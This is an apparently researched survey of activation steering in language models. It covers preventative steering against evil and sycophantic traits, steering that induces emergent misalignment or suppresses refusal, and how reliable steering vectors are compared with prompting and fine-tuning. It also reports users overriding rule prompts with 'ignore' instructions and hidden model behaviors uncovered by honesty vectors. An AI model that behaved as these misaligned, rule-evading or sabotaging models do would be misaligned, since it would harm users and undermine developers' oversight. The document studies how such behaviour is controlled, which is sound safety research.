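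Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, observed this reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. By the chain rule, the loss changes with the strength *ε* according to

d*L*/d*ε* = Σ ∇*L* · *v*

where ∇*L* is the gradient with respect to the activations at each token, and the sum runs over all tokens. While the sum is negative, training pushes the activations toward the trait. Once it is positive, training pushes them away, and a stronger vector makes the loss worse. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but Grant and colleagues mostly used a strength of 2. After that training, the model's own activations were less evil along the vector than before it began. The reversal is only part of the explanation, because removing this component of the gradient weakened the protection without eliminating it.

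Preventative steering lowered a model's evil score after training on strongly evil data. The score fell from 91.7 to 33.3, and to 2.8 at a steering strength of 9. A random vector of the same length made almost no difference. The method was much weaker against hallucination, where the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. It can also block learning that the developer wants. When Grant and colleagues wrote the evil training answers entirely in capital letters, a model trained without the vector used capitals 99.4% of the time, and one trained with it only 50.8%. Stronger vectors blocked the capitals as well as the evil trait.

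### What does it cost compared with steering afterward?

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, compared the two approaches by teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. They expected this to increase hallucination, since new facts look much like invented ones to the model. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. They then applied just enough steering to return hallucination to its original level. Steering after training cut accuracy to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%. Preventative steering also preserved the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, whereas steering after training lowered it substantially.

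This is good evidence that adding a vector during training can do less damage than adding one later, although it comes from one small model. But a steady MMLU score doesn't rule out other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that showed hallucination or sycophancy and varied the strength of the vector. MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points in any series, but refusal often changed far more.

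With the hallucination vector at full strength, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 4.4% of harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 72.3% without it. Training on the hallucination data had badly damaged the model's ability to refuse such requests, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. But hallucination scores stayed at 70% or above in all three models. In Llama, the sycophancy vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise.

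Developers can get some of the same protection without changing the model's activations. Inoculation prompting puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples and leaves it out after training. In Grant and colleagues' main comparison, this lowered the evil score about as much as preventative steering did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.9 with inoculation prompting, compared with 55.8 with preventative steering.

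Preventative steering clearly outperformed inoculation prompting when the model was already evil. During further training on evil data, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points relative to unprotected training, while a set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7.

In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani (2026) reports that preventative steering matched or beat inoculation prompting in several settings. Inoculated models were also often more likely to misbehave when the training instruction reappeared. A commenter objected that the tests of emergent misalignment used only eight questions. Without either protection, the misalignment rates were 1.4% and 2.6%, so there was little misalignment to prevent.

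Preventative steering applies a cognitive intervention during training to change what the model learns from gradient descent, so it doesn't belong to just one of Pope's categories. It is stronger evidence for his wider argument than steering a finished model, because it improves the training method he relied on most. The developer still needs to know which trait to guard against.

### Steering that causes misalignment

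The same tools can also make a model worse. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then ran both it and the original on the same programming requests. They added the average difference in activations to the original model. With this steering, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 19.8% after fine-tuning and none for the original model. Steering caused more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models they tested.

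The effect depended heavily on steering strength. In one series, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a strength of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 answers at that strength were coherent, so the drop does not show that the model had become safe again. The effect also depended on the vector, since vectors from secure code had no comparable effect.

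Cao and colleagues may also have measured something narrower than "emergent misalignment". Their benchmarks consist of harmful requests, whereas Betley's models gave malicious answers to open-ended questions and could still refuse harmful requests. The vector may have worked partly by suppressing refusal, as intervening on Arditi's refusal direction did. Either way, a developer who tests only the unsteered model will miss the vector's effects, and Cao and colleagues recommend testing the steered model.

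### Several traits at once

Developers would want a model to have more than one good trait, so they would need to combine vectors. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at full strength. Both traits persisted in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. All 40 of these pairs combined two traits that the model did not show strongly by default.

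In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing preferences in the two models that Chen and colleagues had used, and tuned the layer and strength for each one. Formal tone and bullet points worked well in both models, but rhyme and screenplay style worked poorly. When they used the vectors for summarizing documents and writing emails, many preferences came through much more weakly than on the short questions used to make the vectors, especially in summaries. Subbiah and colleagues warn that readings along such vectors may be just as unreliable on unfamiliar data, which would be a problem for data screening.

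Combining two vectors lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points, depending on the model and method. The method that kept the text most coherent scales every vector to length 1 and averages them:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · (1/*n*) Σ *v*ⱼ/‖*v*ⱼ‖

With four vectors, each contributes only a quarter of the total steering strength *α*. Raising *α* restores each vector's strength but risks damaging the text, and the right value may change with each vector added. With four preferences at once, most methods produced text that expressed them weakly or not at all.

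### Do trait scores measure character?

Persona vectors strengthen the case for white-box control because they combine reading, steering and training in one method. A developer can describe a trait in a sentence, monitor it during fine-tuning and reduce how much of it the model learns.

The usual measure of success is much narrower than character. The test questions and the rubric come from the same description as the vector, and each test is a single exchange with no lasting consequences. Grant and colleagues capped answers at 500 tokens. Chen and colleagues checked their judge model against human ratings, but only for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge for all 53 of their traits, though it was also one of the two models they studied.

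A model can also score high on a trait by exaggerating it. Wang and colleagues write that steering with the toxic persona feature produces answers like those of a comically evil character. A judge can easily recognize such answers, but developers have more reason to worry about a model that is helpful in nearly every conversation and harmful in a few. Steering that removes the exaggerated behavior may not change such a model.

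Scores can also depend heavily on which questions are asked. According to the commenter on Samyani's post, the rate of misaligned answers in Betley's original study fell by about two-thirds when the researchers switched from their eight main questions to a new set.

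## How reliable is steering, and what does it cost?

Most of the results so far are averages over many prompts. A vector can make a model more honest on average but less honest on some prompts. It can also damage abilities unrelated to honesty. Both problems are common even on short prompts that call for a single answer.

### When steering has the opposite effect

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. They used contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of two-option questions in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the log-odds of the answer that shows the behavior, then fitted a straight line to the results. The line slopes upward if the vector works as intended and downward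 if adding the vector makes the behavior less likely.

Every behavior had some questions with downward slopes, and in several datasets nearly half the questions did. An average can hide this. If steering raises the log-odds by 3 on six questions and lowers them by 1 on four, the average change is +1.4, although 40% of the questions moved the wrong way. A downward slope means that more steering lowers the log-odds of the right option on that question, though the model may still favor that option by a wide margin.

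Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B in their examples, but some datasets were still much easier to steer when the wanted answer was A, and others when it was B. Many also showed a bias toward "Yes" or "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They tended to transfer worse when the new instructions changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is awkward for developers, who often want steering to produce behavior the model would not otherwise show.

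### A small faulty component

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace some reversals to a small part of the vector. They choose a target first word for each behavior, such as the "I" that opens "I can't help with that", and use a loss *L* that is high when this word is unlikely. They then measure how sharply *L* curves as the steering vector changes. Along a unit direction *e*, the curvature is

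*e*ᵀ*He*

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *L* with respect to the vector. Most directions have little curvature. Along a few "sharp" directions, however, the later layers amplify a small push into large changes in the output, and these changes differ between inputs. Azizi and colleagues estimate the 15 sharpest directions and subtract them from the steering vector:

*v*(cleaned) = *v* − Σ (*e*ⱼ · *v*)*e*ⱼ

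Cleaning typically removes only 1–5% of the vector's squared length. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the cleaned vector did better than the ordinary one in all 25 comparisons of generated text. The largest differences were in refusal. At one layer, an ordinary vector meant to strengthen refusal cut Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 78% to 36%, while cleaned vectors raised them to 88–98%. Reversing the sign of the faulty vector helped less than cleaning it.

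The most dramatic figures from Azizi and colleagues are weaker evidence. They report that sharp directions reverse the behavior on 53–100% of inputs, but these rates are for the sharp component alone, scaled up to full length, and the ordinary vector contains only a little of that component. They also count an input as reversed whenever the target word ends up less likely than an opposing word, even if steering did not cause this. Random directions scored 60–86% in most conditions. The refusal results are more convincing because they include an unsteered baseline.

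The vectors may also have been noisy, since each came from only 20 pairs of examples. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. When Azizi and colleagues tried Arditi's refusal direction, it produced 100% refusal without any cleaning. So refusal was easy to strengthen in these models, and the problem was the particular vector.

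### Which behaviors steer well?

Tan and colleagues found that some behaviors barely responded to steering. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation *ρ* of 0.77, where 1 means the datasets fall in the same order for both models. How well steering works therefore seems to depend more on the behavior, or on the examples used to define it, than on the model.

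In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared how well steering worked for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. They added every vector at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the answers showed the behavior, from 0 to 100. Personality traits averaged 90.8, misaligned behaviors (such as deception and manipulation) 71.3, stock characters (such as pirates and vegan advocates) 67.1, and impersonations of public figures (such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing) 51.4. Results for formatting varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did not for writing in capital letters.

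Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. A steering vector for Marie Curie might change the style of an answer without making the model draw on facts about her life. The model had that knowledge, since a simple prompt produced much better impersonations.

This explanation fits the averages, but the experiment does not isolate knowledge as the cause. Impersonation also requires many things to change together, and steering at another layer might have worked better. The scores measure behavior after steering, not the gain over the unsteered model, so a trait such as agreeableness may have scored high even without steering. The misalignment tests measured how well vectors could *add* deception or hallucination, and success at this is more useful to an attacker than to a developer who wants to remove these behaviors.

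### What stronger steering costs

If steering is too weak, a developer can raise its strength, but this helps only up to a point. Bas and Novak found that as they raised the strength, the target behavior first grew stronger and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a possible explanation. During training, the later layers adapt to activations from a particular region. A small push leaves an activation in or near that region, but a large one can move it to a region the later layers were not trained to process.

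Steering can severely damage a model's accuracy and coherence. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool that selects sparse autoencoder features from a written description of the wanted behavior. They steered models toward 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic, while the models answered 171 exam questions. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in a 70-billion-parameter one, partly because some answers were too incoherent to state a choice in the required format. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), steering gpt-oss-20b toward refusal, prompt injection or wealth-seeking produced broken text in almost every example.

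These results depend on the strengths the researchers chose, and a gentler setting might have done less harm. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) instead asks how much a developer can increase a behavior for a given loss of ability. The largest increase possible at each accepted loss forms a "frontier". Suppose that strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 increase a behavior by 5, 12 and 20 points and could lower accuracy by up to 0.5, 2 and 6 points. A developer who accepts a loss of 3 points would choose a strength of 1, and one who accepts only 1 point would choose 0.5.

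Raj drew such frontiers for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using contrastive activation addition. The seven behaviors included sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and accepting correction, and Raj steered each one both up and down, which gives 56 cases. He first chose a layer by its effect on the behavior. He then tried strengths from −2 to 2 and measured accuracy on three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. A strength *α* qualified under a budget *ε* if

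min *L*ₖ(*α*) ≥ −*ε*

where *L*ₖ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark *k*. This rule is strict, because even the pessimistic estimate for the worst benchmark has to stay within the budget. Among the qualifying strengths, Raj chose the one with the largest behavioral effect.

He then fixed the layer and strength and tested them on new questions. This matters because a researcher who tries many settings tends to pick one that did well by luck on the questions used to choose it. A setting passed if the behavioral effect was still clear and all three benchmarks stayed within the allowed limit.

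| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases where some steering qualified | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The behavioral effect was nearly the same on new questions. Across the 109 different settings Raj chose, the probability of the wanted answer rose by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used to choose them and 12.4 on the new ones. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Of the 24 settings under the 1-point budget, 23 kept their behavioral effect, but only nine stayed within the permitted loss. Raj notes that some of these failures may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage.

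With steering settings chosen to stay within the 3-point limit on the three benchmarks, accuracy on school mathematics still fell by an average of 10.24 points. However, the mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%, and stronger steering generally raised it more.

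Control over multiple-choice answers did not always carry over to free writing. It did for sycophancy, which a judge model scored in written answers at 1.35 out of 4 with steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered, so a developer trying to reduce made-up facts would have slightly increased them.

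The trade-off also appears in methods other than Raj's. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, most of them forms of steering, in two Gemma 2 models. Stronger effects generally came with greater side effects. With prompts in other languages, the intended effect often persisted, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

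### Can developers predict what will work?

Developers usually find a good layer and strength by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls the usual way of tuning strength ad hoc and warns that it can give brittle results. A test that predicted whether steering would work would save effort and might show which behaviors developers should not rely on steering to control.

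*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes such a test, which requires no training. It uses the logit lens, a technique that takes the model's last step, which scores every possible next token, and applies it to activations from earlier layers. A concept's linear readability at a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct answer already has the highest score there.

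He compared readability with the effect of steering on 24 concepts, using sets of prompts matched in size and format. A concept's highest readability at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with *ρ* between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. For example, the continent concept had a peak readability of about 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77 in Llama 8B. Concepts about odd and even numbers had readabilities below 0.05, and steering typically changed their probabilities by less than 0.01.

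Some of this correlation comes from concepts that were neither readable nor steerable. Among concepts with a readability above 0.1, *ρ* was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it was at least 0.84 in the other three. When Billa compared concepts whose prompts differed in format and number of answers, *ρ* was 0.18, too small to distinguish from chance. All these tests used one-token answers. Honesty has no single correct token, so it is unclear how well the method would predict whether honesty can be steered.

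The method does suggest another reason why a good probe can be a poor guide to steering. Billa trained a probe that classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer of a model, yet steering at the early layers did nothing. He argues that steering works only if the information is in a form that the output step can use. If only a nonlinear probe can recover the information, steering with a simple difference of averages will fail, though other methods might work. If even the nonlinear probe finds nothing, he claims that no steering method can work. This claim goes beyond his evidence, since a different probe might find what his missed.

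In Gemma 2 2B, vectors for factual concepts had no effect at the middle layers and worked only at late ones. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15 of 32, so some of their poor results for public figures may be due to their choice of layer.

Braun found two other warning signs in the examples. Across 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B, steering was less reliable when the activation differences that are averaged to make the vector disagreed in direction, and when the positive and negative examples lay close together along the vector relative to their scatter. When the differences disagree, their average can represent them poorly. For example, the average of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (3, 0), which is close to both, but the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3) is (1, 0), which is about a third as long as either and points well away from both.

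Bas and Novak, by contrast, found no relationship between how far apart their two groups of examples were and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). They measured the difference between the groups' averages without dividing by the spread within each group, which may explain the disagreement. A large difference doesn't separate the groups well if the examples within each are spread even more widely.

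### Bad vectors and the limits of any single vector

A better method can correct some of these failures, but others would affect any method that adds the same vector to every input. A simple calculation shows the difference. For a small push, the change in the log-odds of the wanted answer on input *i* is approximately

Δᵢ ≈ *α* *g*ᵢ · *v*

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of those log-odds with respect to the activation. Steering backfires on every input for which *g*ᵢ · *v* is negative. Suppose that the gradients for two inputs are (1, 2) and (1, −2). The vector (0, 1) helps on the first and harms on the second, but (1, 0) helps on both. A developer who started with (0, 1) had a bad vector and could find a better one. If the gradients are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), however, every vector that helps on one input harms on the other.

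Several results point to faults that developers can fix. Removing the sharp component improved generation, even though the result was still a single fixed vector. Yang and colleagues found that trained interventions tended to have better trade-offs than simple averages. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering OLMo 3 7B only at the last prompt token and the first few answer tokens kept most of the effect and preserved more of the model's general ability. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces the damage from one kind of steering to changes in which earlier tokens the model attends to, and proposes a vector adjustment that reduces the damage.

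Braun built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which used different combinations of instructions, worked examples and the answer itself. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Yet with each kind, steering moved 29–43% of test questions the wrong way, and largely the same datasets were hard to steer. Braun concludes that adding the same vector every time is too simple for some behaviors. But he made all seven kinds of vector by averaging activation differences at the same layer of one model, so a vector trained by gradient descent might still do better.

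A developer can avoid this limit by making the intervention depend on the input, as conditional steering and Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors do. The limits of a single vector are therefore not limits on white-box access in general, but they do weaken the idea that one easily computed vector can control a behavior on every input.

### What would a safety use require?

How reliable steering needs to be depends on what else protects against the failure. A vector that makes a chatbot flatter users less on average may be worth using even if it sometimes increases flattery. But if steering is the main safeguard against an agent sabotaging its owner's work, one failure can matter more than thousands of successes.

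An average effect can't establish that kind of reliability. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, many answers received either the lowest or the highest behavior score, so an average near the middle described few answers. A safety test has to count failures on individual inputs, including those where the model would have behaved well without steering and behaved worse with it. It also has to measure the model's ability at the same steering strength.

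The number of tests also limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Tan and colleagues' larger datasets had about 500 test questions each. A perfect score on 500 questions would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, or six in every 1,000 decisions. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 tests without a failure.

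As Pope points out, developers can reset a model after every trial, which makes so many tests feasible. But the calculation applies only to inputs like those in the test, not to prompts that an attacker designs to defeat the vector or to long tasks in which the effect may fade.

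## Does steering control behavior better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Prompting doesn't require access to a model's internals, so steering shows the value of that access only where it does something a prompt can't. In the first large-scale comparison, from January 2025, prompting beat every kind of steering. A few trained steering methods have since overtaken prompting on the same benchmark, but they have more in common with fine-tuning than with the simple steering vectors of 2023.

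### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could make a model work a given concept into its answers. If the concept was the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model had to mention the bridge while still answering an ordinary request. The concepts came from published labels of sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and there were 500 for each of two layers per model.

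GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), relevance to the request (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

*S* = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1.33.

For each concept, the steering methods could learn from 144 example texts, half of which contained the concept. Wu and colleagues then tried 14 steering strengths on five requests and scored the best one on five others. For prompting, they had a language model write an instruction about the concept, which they put before the request. They did not tune the prompts similarly, so the setup, if anything, favored steering.

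Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to the weights, scored 0.615. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It uses a vector that Wu and colleagues trained both to detect a concept and to produce it. The difference of averages, the usual way to compute a steering vector, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165.

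LoReFT came second, with a score of 0.741. *AxBench* classifies it as fine-tuning, but it learns an edit to the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The finding that fine-tuning beats steering therefore depends partly on how the two are defined.

The simple vectors did much better at detecting whether a text contained a concept. The difference of averages had an AUROC of 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 that Wu and colleagues got by asking a language model. However, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of this task didn't require access to a model's internals. Probes again scored well at detection (0.940) and badly at steering (0.098).

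These concepts are also unusually easy to prompt for, because each comes with a short description and many concern particular words or topics. Honesty can be harder to prompt for. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, telling models to be truthful did not make them more truthful, but steering did. The *AxBench* ranking may therefore not hold for the properties that matter most for safety.

### How steering caught up

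Several of the same researchers soon narrowed the gap with prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains vectors on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. Adding the vector is meant to make the answer with the concept more probable, and removing its direction is meant to make the other answer more probable. In the 9-billion-parameter model, RePS scored 0.892, up from 0.630 for ReFT-r1 at the same layer, but prompting scored 1.075. Prompting also led in Gemma 3 27B, by 1.547 to 1.269.

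Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally hard. They therefore trained a method that sets the strength for each token from that token's own activation:

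*h*′ = *h* + *α* · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *z*

Here *z* is the steering direction, and *w* and *b* are learned. They applied this at every layer and trained it to reproduce the activations that a prompt causes. The method scored higher than prompting in both Gemma 2 models, though in the smaller one the answers became noticeably less relevant. One possible reason it beat the prompting it was trained to imitate is that the example answers came from a stronger model, so the method could learn from better answers than the small model would have written.

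FLAS, the method in Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trains one module for all concepts. The module reads a description *c* of the concept and moves the activation in three steps:

*h*ₖ₊₁ = *h*ₖ + (*T*/3) · *f*(*h*ₖ, *t*ₖ, *c*)

*T* sets the overall strength, and *t*ₖ measures how far along the process is. The module recomputes each push from the current activation, so the path can curve.

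The table shows scores at layer 20 of each model, on concepts that the trained methods had seen in training.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

FLAS also outscored prompting on concepts that were not in its training data, 1.015 to 0.762 in the smaller model but only 1.113 to 1.091 in the larger one. The 95% confidence interval for FLAS's score in the smaller model is 0.968 to 1.060. If its score in the larger model is about as uncertain, its lead there could be noise. FLAS is also a far bigger intervention than a steering vector. Its module for the smaller model has about 98 million trained parameters, compared with roughly 2,000 numbers in a vector,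 and Jin and colleagues trained it on 16,000 concepts.

A steering method can score well on *AxBench* and still seriously damage a model's other abilities. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vector's strength together with its direction and added the vector at only four tokens of the prompt. This method scored higher than prompting in Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060) but lower in Gemma 2 9B. They then gave the Qwen model school arithmetic problems while pushing it toward unrelated concepts. Accuracy was 97.0% with no intervention, 93.4% with prompting, 79.2% with the four-token vector and 6.9% with a vector added at every token.

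Beaglehole and colleagues report in a February 2026 *Science* paper that steering with learned directions can improve a model's abilities beyond what standard prompting achieves. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, they steered open models with 512 concepts, from fears to places, and improved performance on narrow tasks such as translating Python code into C++. If steering does improve abilities more than prompting, the extra control comes from drawing out an ability the model already has, which is closer to what Turner and colleagues had hoped for than adding a topic to an answer.

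### The dispute over Llama 2

The comparison with fine-tuning began as an argument between two AI safety researchers, Alex Turner and Ryan Greenblatt. Turner, who had led the work on the love and hate vectors, thought the sycophancy vector had reduced sycophancy in Llama 2 below the level that Meta, the model's developer, had reached by fine-tuning. Greenblatt asked how Turner knew that fine-tuning couldn't do the same. He guessed that Meta had never trained against obvious sycophancy, and that such training would get rid of it.

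Turner and his colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning, using the same multiple-choice questions for both. They fine-tuned only the layer where they added the steering vector. The fine-tuned models chose the intended answer on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions. The researchers then had another model, Claude 2, judge longer written answers. In a post on the results, Turner reported that steering generalized better than fine-tuning, and that using both had a larger effect than using either alone.

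Readers pointed out that the evidence for combining steering and fine-tuning came from making the model *more* sycophantic. When the aim was to reduce sycophancy, each method alone brought it to about zero on the test questions. One commenter concluded that Greenblatt had been right, since fine-tuning removed the problem and steering added nothing measurable. Turner replied that he had predicted the benefits would add up, and that this test couldn't show whether they did because each method already reached zero alone. He offered to repeat the experiment with harder questions.

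He also had a reason to expect a combined benefit. Fine-tuning on a question reduces the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the intended answer. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's score for that answer is

−(1 − *p*)

Once *p* reaches 0.99, the slope is only −0.01, so further training on the question changes the model very little. A steering vector doesn't weaken in this way, because it is computed from the difference between the activations on the two answers, whichever one the model prefers. Another commenter suggested giving more weight in training to answers the model rated unlikely, which might give fine-tuning some of the same benefit.

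The post's comparison with prompting was weaker. The prompts included a few examples of the behavior but no instruction to avoid sycophancy. The non-sycophantic examples seemed to make one model slightly more sycophantic. Panickssery agreed that the comparison needed better prompts.

Heyman and Vandeputte later made a fairer comparison, which also measured how well each method added bad traits. Their prompts explicitly told the model to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, and they adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompting then had an average trait score of 95.7, compared with 30.2 for a difference-of-averages vector and 96.4 for their own trained method.

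Later studies that compare steering with fine-tuning on shared data use other behaviors, so they don't replace the harder sycophancy test that Turner offered to run. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 tasks, such as writing C++ or making text more positive, in four models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its method keeps each steering direction fixed but learns how strongly to apply it in each context, using ten example answers per task. The method matched or beat LoRA trained on the same ten answers. However, it also used 50 to 200 labeled prompts to find its direction, and the researchers restricted LoRA to a very small change so that the two methods would be similar in size.

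With larger training sets, fine-tuning seems to do at least as well as steering. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares LoRA with a shift adapter, a lighter trained method, on 500 *AxBench* concepts. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, a small but statistically significant difference. Greenblatt's skepticism has therefore held up fairly well where there is enough data to fine-tune on.

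Turner's idea that steering adds to other methods also has some support, at least for prompting. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, Gemma 2 9B followed formatting instructions 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone and 93.1% with a prompt and steering together. The answers were about equally coherent in both cases.

### Which part of the 2023 argument gains?

When fine-tuning outperforms steering, the result supports Pope and Belrose's main claim, because fine-tuning is white-box optimization. The best steering methods also support it, because they too were produced by gradient descent. The steering methods that rely most on finding a meaningful direction and least on optimizing its effect did poorly on *AxBench*.

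Bad labels may explain part of that failure. Wu and colleagues suspected that the published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features were too shallow, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that such features can outperform simple baselines. Understanding a model's internals may help more than the first results suggested. Still, the benchmark results so far mostly support what Pope told Soares, that optimization works without understanding.

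Prompting requires no access to the weights, yet on *AxBench* it worked better than most ways of editing activations. This counts against the idea that developers need cognitive interventions to control what a model does. It counts much less against the need for white-box optimization, because models follow instructions so well only after developers have trained them to, as they had with all the Gemma models in these tests. Developers needed inside access to make the models controllable, but afterward it added little for behaviors that a person can describe in a sentence.

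Pope counted prompting among the kinds of control that developers have over AI, so strong results for prompting support his conclusion that AI is easy to control. They don't support the white-box reason for that conclusion, which is that developers can inspect and change a model's internals.

### What only inside access offers

Users can contradict a prompt by adding more text. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave models 20 rules about what to keep out of their answers, then had users tell the models to ignore those rules. In Gemma 3 27B, a steering vector scored 0.734 at keeping the forbidden content out while still giving good answers. A system prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. Without an attack, prompting was better than steering at suppressing concepts. The researchers note that more capable models are better at following instructions, including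 instructions to ignore earlier ones.

Bao and colleagues also found prompting weakest when a user's request was written to suppress the concept. A steering vector adds no text that a user could extract or argue with, which could matter in a long conversation or when the model detects that it is being tested. Users can still counteract steering indirectly, as jailbreaks do when they lower a model's activation along the refusal direction.

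Steering can also reveal information that questioning doesn't. In Herbster and colleagues' tests on models with hidden behaviors, an AI investigator succeeded about twice as often with an honesty vector as with questioning alone. This is better evidence for the value of access to a model's internals than any *AxBench* score, because the task was to uncover what the model wouldn't say about itself.

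Finding a good steering direction also takes little data. Beaglehole and colleagues needed fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one GPU, according to UC San Diego. This makes steering attractive when a developer has too few examples to fine-tune on, though prompting needs no examples.

Steering also lets the developer adjust the strength of an effect on a continuous scale. A developer can prompt for "slightly more formal" language but can't raise the strength from 0.3 to 0.4. This control is useful only if changing the strength has a predictable effect, and in the original *AxBench* tests, increasing it made every steering method worse at following the user's request. FLAS avoided most of this decline. In the larger model, its answers stayed relevant and fluent as *T* rose from 0.5 to 4, although its training had covered only values up to 2.

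For researchers, the most distinctive use of steering is testing explanations of what a model's features represent. Suppose someone claims that a certain feature represents apple trees. Prompting the model to discuss apple trees provides no evidence about that feature, but if activating the feature produces text about apple trees, that is causal evidence for the label. *Steering LLMs?* uses steering this way to check feature labels that might merely reflect quirks of a dataset.

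Such a test can mislead if the method has too much freedom to learn. When Hsu and colleagues trained only the steering strength, even a random direction or a single neuron per layer could produce the wanted behavior on several tasks, though usually less well than a direction found by a probe. In those cases much of the effect came from the learned strengths, so success did not show that the direction represented the concept. The directions that LoRA learned steered effectively but were only slightly better than random at detecting the concepts, so a developer who used them could change the model's behavior without learning what the model represents.

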